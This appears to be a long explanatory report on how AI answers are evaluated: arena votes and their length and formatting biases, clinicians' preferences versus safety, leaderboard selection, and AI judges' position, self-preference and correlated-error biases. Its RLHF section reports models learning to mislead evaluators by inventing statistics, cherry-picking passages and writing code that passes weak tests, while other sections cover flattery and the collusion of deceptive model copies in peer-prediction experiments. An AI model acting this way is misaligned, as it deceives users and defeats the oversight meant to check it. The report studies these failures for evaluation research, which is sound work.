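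Confident wording made little difference on average. An answer with tentative phrases won about 47.5% of votes against an otherwise identical answer without them, and assertive phrases also lowered the share slightly, to about 49%. But voters' preferences varied widely, and many were the opposite of the average.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined formatting and length on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They used about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models and measured only the text visible when the user voted. When they considered formatting alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. When they also accounted for length and language, the figure for bold text fell to 11%, and length raised the odds by 8%. Longer answers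 tend to contain more bold text and lists, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%, more than bold text or length did.

A leaderboard can adjust for such features by adding them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(odds that A wins) = a − b + g × (A's length − B's length)

The computer estimates *g* and the scores together from all the votes. In the example of the two equally accurate models, the logarithm of the odds is 0.20. If length accounts for all of it, the last term becomes 0.20 and the 35-point gap between the two scores disappears.

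On Compar:IA, the full adjustment for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking is closer to the models' real ability. Adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven capability tests they used for comparison, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The raw ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that covered 38 of the models, was 0.72. It fell to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and to 0.64 after the full adjustment.

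One reason may be that better models also write more complete and better organised answers, so adjusting for presentation removes some real quality along with the bias. Votes alone can't separate quality from bias, which would take an experiment where people see the same content with different formatting. Until someone runs one, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which at least shows readers how much a model's position depends on presentation.

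### Preference and clinical safety

Expert voters should be better at recognising a well-presented wrong answer. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. The clinicians compared answers from 13 models without knowing which model had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities, where −1 or −2 meant the answer was unsafe or seriously misleading.

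The clinicians' favourite model, gpt-oss-120b, failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time. The next two models in the preference ranking failed 7.2% and 5.0% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second from last, failed 6.8% of the time. A hospital that chose the top model would therefore have chosen one of the least safe by the same clinicians' ratings. However, the models did not all answer the same cases, and some had to interpret medical images more often, so part of the difference in failure rates may come from the cases. The type of case clearly affected the results, since answers about heart tracings failed on accuracy or harmlessness 89.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. If both answers to a case were dangerous, votes for the better one would not reveal it.

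Comparing each clinician's vote with the same clinician's ratings avoids the problem of unequal cases. In 5,168 such comparisons, clinicians rarely voted for the answer they considered worse. They had rated the winner less harmless than the loser in 4.0% of cases and less accurate in 2.1%. But the winner was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of cases and no better on accuracy in 39.0%. Most of these were ties, so something other than that rating had to decide the vote.

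Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Clarity and completeness can be merits in medical advice, so this doesn't prove bad judgment. The results suggest that clinicians mostly reject an answer when they see that it is more dangerous, but that a ranking built from their votes also reflects much besides safety.

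### Choosing the version that voters like

A public ranking gives developers a reason to find out what voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

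Publishing only the best of many results raises a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies, and chance moves each copy's rating by about 10 points in either direction. The highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap and that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. The intervals do overlap, but a developer who can discard the lower result still benefits from this noise.

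A lucky rating should fade as a published model collects new votes, but an advantage gained by choosing the version that best suits voters' tastes will last. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. The 35 points that longer answers earned in the earlier example could therefore move a model up several places. In another experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

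Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its policy, updated in April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release, and must make that model public within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. These rules prevent a developer from advertising the score of a model that nobody can use, but a developer could still test many versions and release the one that voters liked best.

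### Training on approval

Developers also use preferences to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so training can reinforce traits that people mistakenly prefer.

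Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human preferences makes its wrong answers harder to detect. They trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using a reward model based on Arena votes. Thirty-five evaluators with access to the story had three minutes per question to decide which of two possible answers was right. Training raised the share of the model's answers that evaluators approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed its accuracy. Evaluators accepted its wrong answers 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7% before training. In a similar experiment with computer programs, evaluators had ten minutes and could run tests, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

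Evaluators described how the trained models had misled them. In the story task, the model invented statistics, picked out passages that suited its answer and argued for wrong answers more consistently than before. In the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious flaws in the story experiment. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. The model being trained saw versions cut so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. They repeated one of the story experiments with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When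 they cut the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so it is unknown how often people would have accepted the corrected model's mistakes.

The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. But the flawed setup resembles the situation this report is about. A reward model without the story, like a reader who can't check a sixty-page analysis, can reward only how convincing the argument sounds. Chandna and colleagues agree that the general risk is real and say that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading models in real products.

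Flattery is the best-known example. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured both satisfaction and honesty. After feedback training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but on a marketplace test the model made more unverified claims and more often misled with technically true statements.

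### Persuasion and judges who cannot check

Even a careful judge may struggle to resist a very persuasive system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

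The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims contributed as much as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned something.

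These participants talked to one persuader and were not grading anything. A judge who sees two answers might do better, because comparing the answers can reveal an error in one of them. But the findings suggest that a judge who can't check the claims shouldn't rely on the feeling of having learned a lot. They also suggest that long answers may succeed in arenas because each additional claim makes an answer more convincing, whether or not the claim is true. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. Arena visitors usually vote as soon as they have read the answers, when persuasion is strongest.

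Persuasion doesn't require false claims either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims passed an accuracy test. An analysis of the maternity ward could mislead the health authority using only true statements if it left out facts that favoured the other side.

### Helping voters judge substance

Statistical adjustment can correct for length and formatting, because a computer can count words and bold phrases, but not for false claims that sound right, because nobody has marked them as false. A tester can also remove some of the advantage beforehand by asking both systems for answers of the same length. Results from the limited AI systems in the persuasion experiment suggest this would make a real difference, although a strict limit would penalise a system whose longer answer was better because it covered more.

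Experts know things that ordinary voters don't, but their votes are more useful if they also rate accuracy and safety separately. Elhassan and colleagues used such ratings to reverse every vote in which a clinician had preferred the less accurate or more harmful answer. Several of the more cautious models moved up in the new ranking, though it still reflected the different cases that each model had answered. Publishing failure rates next to the ranking would show whether the winning model was good enough to use.

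Giving evaluators more time and access to sources addresses the problem more directly. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes, but took the correct answers from groups of three to five people who had read the same kind of stories without a time limit. Effort alone was not enough for the programming evaluators, who spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them but still made more mistakes. On Compar:IA, the advantage of bold text was about 75% smaller in conversations with several exchanges than in those with only one. People who read more may pay less attention to formatting, but users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

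For the sixty-page analysis, the authority could give judges the birth records and the studies it cites, and pay them for several days' work. These judges would catch more errors than Arena visitors, though not all of them. The authority could also tell them if a system had instructions to argue for closure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive.

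### When preference is part of the answer

Arena's operators defended private testing partly by arguing that models should suit their users. According to The Decoder, they wrote that if it helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a fair reply when the right answer depends only on what the reader wants. People are the right judges of tone and clarity when they ask for a wedding speech, a gentler version of a difficult email or a clearer explanation of a diagnosis, though the diagnosis itself still has to be correct.

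Even then, ranking models by average preference can mislead people about which one they would like best. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average voter prefers an answer with a table, but that 42% of users would rather have the same answer without one. In their simulation, for 53% of users, the best single model was not the one that was best for the average user.

Moral and political questions need more care, because preferring an outcome is different from preferring an answer. Whether safer births justify a drive forty minutes longer depends partly on what the region's families value, so their preferences belong in the decision. Votes for the better-written analysis would not measure those preferences, nor would votes by people who live elsewhere. The authority could instead settle the medical estimates separately, describe both options to local families at equal length, and ask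 which they would choose. By contrast, someone who asks whether they treated their sister unfairly may well prefer the reply that takes their side, but that preference is not evidence that they were fair.

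## AI models that judge other models' answers

Specialists who need several days to check one analysis cannot score thousands, so testers often use an AI judge instead. The judge can grade answers directly. It can also have a narrower role in peer prediction, estimating how much one answer helps to predict another without having to decide whether either is right.

### Prompting and validating a judge

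The prompt for an AI judge usually describes its role, the question, the answer and the scale to use. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) told ten models to be helpful, respectful and honest, and had them rate one quality of a summary at a time, such as completeness, with a whole number from 1 to 5. Other testers ask the judge whether an answer is right or wrong, or show it several answers and ask which is best.

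When a judge compares two answers, the order in which they appear can decide the result. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models from 2024 make 9,312 comparisons, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The judges chose a different answer in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. A judge choosing at random would do so in only half of the pairs, so the order must have influenced the verdicts. The answer shown first won 77.8% of the time. Testers can count a reversed verdict as a tie, but more than half of these pairs would then produce no preference.

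Testers usually validate a judge by comparing its scores with people's. Li and colleagues did this with Kendall's tau, which the EuroExec study used for human graders. They also trained a separate program for each judge to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's, based on features such as the text's length and reading difficulty. For each text, they then averaged the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable. These averages agreed with human experts better than any single judge or fixed panel did, and the benefit peaked at about five to eight judges.

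This kind of validation has the same weakness as an expert panel's answer key, because a judge that finds an error the specialists missed loses marks.

### Grading with and without the answer key

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, got around this problem by using a computer to work out the correct answers to 755 questions. The answers came from 45,441 experimental records on perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystalline materials to turn light into electricity. Some questions asked for the median efficiency of a type of cell, and others asked how many papers met a certain condition. Checking such an answer by hand would require going through hundreds of papers.

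Six systems answered every question, for a total of 4,530 answers. All six used the same small model, Qwen3-14B, to write their answers. One relied on the model's memory, four searched the research papers, and one could also query the database in SQL, a language for retrieving and calculating with stored records. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers without knowing which system had produced each one, and marked 20.4% of them correct.

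| What the judge saw | Agreement with the truth (kappa) | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Question, answer and retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The judge was almost perfect when it had the answer key and only had to compare two results, but it rejected nearly a third of the correct answers when it didn't have the key. The retrieved passages hardly helped, because eight passages cannot confirm a median calculated from hundreds of papers. Without the key, the judge did little better than chance on comparisons between materials and on trends over several years.

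The judge was nevertheless very consistent. When Han and colleagues had it grade 300 answers again without the key, it gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time, so a tester who measured only reliability would have thought it excellent.

The total score can also hide mistakes. If *a* is a system's true accuracy, *r* the share of correct answers that the judge rejects and *w* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the judge will report an accuracy of

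a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

With the retrieved material, this comes to 0.204 × 0.668 + 0.796 × 0.089, or about 21%, which is almost exactly the true figure because the two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

A judge like this could still rank systems correctly. The formula equals w + a(1 − r − w), which rises with *a* as long as *r* and *w* add up to less than 1 and are the same for every system. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove a more general version of this result for right-or-wrong grading, and prove that it fails when the scale has three or more levels. The same grades can then fit different patterns of judging errors that can imply opposite rankings, however many answers the judge grades.

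In the solar cell study, the judge's error rates differed widely between systems. Without the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that used SQL, but only 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched papers. It estimated the SQL system's accuracy at 66.4%, but the true figure was 52.6%. Wrong answers based on a database query look precise, and without the queries, the judge could not detect that one had calculated a mean instead of a median. It accepted 26.0% of the SQL system's wrong answers when shown the queries and their results, and 0.8% when given the answer key.

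Two small judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, did much worse. Both ranked the memory-only system first, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Qwen3-14B had written the answers itself, so it may have repeated the same recall errors when judging them.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model often gives its own answers better marks than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 real questions from American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the authors' names. To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

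self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

A model's self-preference is how many places higher it ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the others place the answer fifth on average and the model places it third, its self-preference is 2. The average self-preference was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including models whose answers the others ranked near the bottom. In simulated conversations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the preference, so it does not depend on seeing a name.

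Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not affect the result. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. But they scored a selection higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

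Hiding the author removed the preference for selections but not for written answers, so the text itself probably plays a part. Awuni and colleagues found that judges even prefer answers by other models from their own family. Judges supported their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. They also predicted such text more easily, giving each word or word fragment about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this familiarity reduced the estimated preference by 61%, though this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the preference persists when judges grade against a detailed list of criteria.

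Much of AI judges' apparent preference for their own answers may come from uncertainty about which answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that the judge had answered badly. It compared how often the judge preferred its own bad answer to a better one with how often it preferred an equally bad answer from another model. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time and other models' wrong answers 28.8% of the time, so only the difference of 6.5 percentage points could be self-preference. In replications of four earlier experiments, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured effect.

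Ansari and colleagues' design avoids this weakness by comparing different judges on the same answer, but it can't separate favouritism from honest error. A model that mistakes an unsafe drug for a safe one will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging. Either way, the model gets an advantage in any ranking it judges. Leaving out a model's verdicts on answers from its own family removes the most obvious part of this advantage.

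### When different models make the same mistakes

Using a judge from another company only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

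Suppose a judge with no answer key marks an answer right whenever it matches the judge's own. The judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and every other question wrong, but 12 of its wrong answers match the judge's, so the judge gives it a score of 72. A stronger model gets 95 questions right, including 15 that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those 15 answers wrong and accepts three of the model's five mistakes because it made the same ones, which gives the model a score of 83. The models' true scores differ by 35 points, but the scores the judge gives them differ by only 11. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real tests, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

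Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are with a relative of Cohen's kappa that bases chance agreement on the two models' accuracy. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time by chance and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 79% of the questions, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.39. The full version also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

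Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, whose answers were known, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%. Similarity still raised scores for all nine judges after the researchers accounted for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, so independent judges may be hardest to find for the strongest systems.

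### Why a jury of similar models adds little

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth little more than two independent ones. It compared their majority verdict with that of 100 people on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The jury agreed with the people 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A tester without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best, so a jury still offers some protection against choosing a bad one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real jury and nine independent judges.

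Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have agreed on a wrong verdict. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a similar example, in which three models were each right about 82% of the time. Their majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, but it would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent.

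*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains this with a simple model. Some questions, a share *π* of the total, mislead every judge. On the rest, each judge makes independent mistakes at a rate *α*. The chance that all *m* judges are wrong is then

π + (1 − π)α^m

With π at 5% and α at 20%, a single judge is wrong 24% of the time, three judges are all wrong 5.8% of the time, and nine are all wrong 5.0% of the time. Adding more judges cannot bring this rate below 5%, and a tester cannot determine that minimum by measuring the correlation between pairs of judges. A tester would learn more from a different source of evidence, such as a program that recalculates the numbers in an answer.

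### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction relies on the intuition that people who honestly report what they know about the same world will give related answers, even if nobody can check those answers.

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the best-known version for questions about people's opinions and experiences. In the method that Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, describes, each respondent answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then scores

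ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the predictions and taking a root. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted, even if it is rare. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions, so they have a reason to predict honestly too.

Suppose a survey asks nurses at the smaller hospital whether they have seen a dangerous delay at night. Everyone knows that there are two possibilities, which are equally likely. Either the problem is serious and 40% of nurses have seen a delay, or it is minor and 10% have. A nurse who has seen a delay treats this as evidence, and now thinks that there is an 80% chance that the problem is serious. She therefore predicts that 34% of nurses will say yes. A nurse who has not seen one puts the chance at 40% and predicts that 22% will say yes. If all the nurses are honest, the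 scores are as follows:

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is serious | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| The problem is minor | −0.83 | +0.16 |

The nurse who has seen a delay expects 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83, or 0.17 points, for saying yes, and −0.12 for saying no. The other nurse expects −0.33 for yes and 0.02 for no. Both expect to score highest by telling the truth, even though the first nurse expects only about a third of her colleagues to agree with her. Rewarding agreement with the majority would have encouraged her to say no.

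### Which of two reasoners predicts the other

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Qiu and colleagues' slides on the idea begin with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4. The larger circumference is three times the smaller one, which makes 3 the obvious answer, but travelling around a circle adds a turn. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam, and its setters had the wrong answer.

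According to the slides, a reasoner with more information can simulate one with less, but not the other way round. For example, someone who knows that the answer to a geometry question is 4 can easily guess that other people will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anybody will say 4. A tester who knows no geometry could therefore ask Alice and Bob to predict each other's answers, and rank Alice higher if she predicts Bob's answer correctly and he fails to predict hers.

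This rule is easy to cheat. Alice can predict Bob honestly but answer the puzzle at random, so that nobody can predict her. The slides therefore replace the separate predictions with a third party, who reads Alice's answer and uses it to predict Bob's.

### Source, target and expert

In the full method, several AI models answer the same question and take turns in two roles, source and target. Another model, the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it. The source's score is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

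score = ln P(target | source) − ln P(target)

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the source scores -0.69. Each model's final score is its average as a source over all targets and experts. The expert can also receive a score for its own predictions under a logarithmic rule, which is strictly proper, like the Brier score.

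The answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long because they included the reasoning, so the expert had to estimate the probability of a whole text. The expert's prompt presented the two models as students called Alice and Bob and included their answers to three earlier questions, from which the expert could learn how their answers tend to be related. A source can therefore help the expert predict the target's answer even when the two disagree. For example, if Alice has avoided traps that caught Bob before, her answer of 4 may help the expert predict his answer of 3.

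### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that if all the others are honest, no model can raise its expected score by misreporting its answer. The proof assumes a shared prior, so all the models and experts must assign the same probability to each combination of answers before anyone answers. An honest source's expected score is then the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Altering the source's answer according to some rule cannot add information about the target's answer, so it cannot raise the expected score. For the same reason, no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score than the honest one.

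But another equilibrium can give the models the same scores. If every model swapped yes and no, and the experts expected this, the answers would contain the same information. Honesty here means that a model reports its own answer, which may be wrong.

A shared prior is unrealistic for models that different companies trained on different data. A second theorem allows priors to differ, provided that all the participants and experts are independent draws from the same varied population. A lie that suits one expert's beliefs gains little from the average of many experts, so with a large enough pool no model can gain more than a small amount, *ε*, by misreporting. If *K* measures how strongly answers can depend on each other and how much priors can differ, the theorem requires both the number of participants and the number of experts to be at least

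(16K/ε) × ln(K/ε + possible answers/δ)

where *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. With K at 2, ε at 0.1, δ at 5% and four possible answers, this comes to about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Smaller pools may work too, since the theorem gives a number that is enough and not the minimum. But the main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success has to stand on its own evidence.

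### What happened in the experiments

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. They first lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Training on direct grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

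Another experiment tested whether each method's scores could distinguish copies of a model told to answer honestly from copies told to answer deceptively. Direct grading by an AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

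Qiu and colleagues explain why a weaker expert does better. An expert that can solve the problem alone learns little from the source, so honest and deceptive sources receive similar scores. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer damages its predictions much more.

A simpler explanation is that most participants were honest and the method just rewards answers that resemble the majority's. To test this, they repeated the experiment with models from different families and, separately, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and the pattern remained. It also appeared with the model that Wen and colleagues had made more misleading by training it on human preferences, so the method can detect deception that a model wasn't prompted to produce.

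Other results are less encouraging. In a comparison of individual answers, peer prediction scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct grading by a judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24, so it may be the better method when a competent judge is available. Choosing an expert is also risky. With Qwen2.5 7B as the participant, one expert gave the honest answer the higher score on only 44% of questions, while the other five did so on 67% to 80%. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing experts on a few questions with known answers.

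The correlation between score and accuracy also varied widely by subject. When the results were averaged for each field, it was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A decision about a maternity ward depends on medical evidence, where the method may help, but also on local facts and values.

### Reciprocal scoring among forecasters

Human forecasters have tried a similar approach, called reciprocal scoring, on questions that never resolve. They earn rewards for predicting what other forecasters will say. For example, two teams could each estimate how many complications the region would have had if the ward had stayed open, and each team's score would depend on how close it came to the other's median estimate.

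The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce accurate forecasts. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is a Schelling point, a choice people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers later became known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes. Both groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that predicting other people's forecasts need not make one's own worse, but it is weaker evidence for unobservable questions, where no outcome will ever show whether the forecasters agree on a wrong answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving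 Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless propose reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is, where scoring against outcomes is difficult.

The method discourages people from using knowledge that the others lack. Suppose an obstetrician learns that the larger hospital is about to lose half its night staff, and now sees only a 40% chance that complications will fall. If she expects the other team, which hasn't heard the news, to say 70%, she will get her best score by saying 70% too. Qiu and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI models in their slides. A model has no reason to report a fact if it knows that nobody else's answer depends on it. They suggest using a large, varied group, in which no model can be sure that it alone knows the fact, but they call this a rule of thumb and say they are not satisfied with it.

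### Common knowledge and common misconceptions

Peer prediction rewards answers that help predict other respondents' answers. Models' answers can predict one another because they reflect the same facts, but also because they repeat a popular misconception or a sentence that every model was trained on. Suppose several models were trained on the same outdated article, which claimed that closing small maternity wards halves complications. When one of them repeats the figure, the expert can more easily predict that figure in the others' answers, so the model gets a high score for a mistake. A model that gives the right figure scores as well only if the expert can predict the misconception from the correct answer, as it could in the puzzle of the circles.

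The findings on correlated errors suggest that such cases are common. Models from many companies may look diverse and still make the same mistakes, and the second theorem does not help if the whole population shares them. The slides propose including people among the respondents, which would add some variety, though people and models have read many of the same things.

Deliberate agreement causes a similar problem. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four copies of Llama, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the copies were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller expert, but they were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

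The theorems also apply to models that choose their answers to maximise their peer prediction scores, whereas existing models were trained in other ways. A model that misleads users because its training rewarded convincing answers will not stop just because a tester scores it differently. Qiu and colleagues accept that the theory alone suggests the method would work only on models trained with it. In their tests, it often worked on ordinary models anyway. However, all the tests used questions with known answers, and the method did best in mathematics and science, where other ways of checking answers are easiest to find.

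## Grading the reasoning instead of the conclusion

A tester who can't tell whether a conclusion is right can still examine the argument for it. For example, nobody knows today whether closing the smaller of two maternity wards would reduce complications, but a reader can check whether an AI's analysis used the right birth records, allowed for snow on the road and considered alternatives such as hiring a night specialist. Grading the argument also avoids rewarding a correct conclusion reached by luck.

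### Good decisions that turn out badly

A good decision under uncertainty can still turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can judge a decision without being swayed by its result. One of their cases describes a 55-year-old man whose heart condition causes him pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Taken literally, these figures mean he would live to 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8 on average with the operation, compared with 65 without it. His physician decides to operate.

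Twenty students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). They saw it twice, far apart in a list of 15 cases, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Across seven such pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

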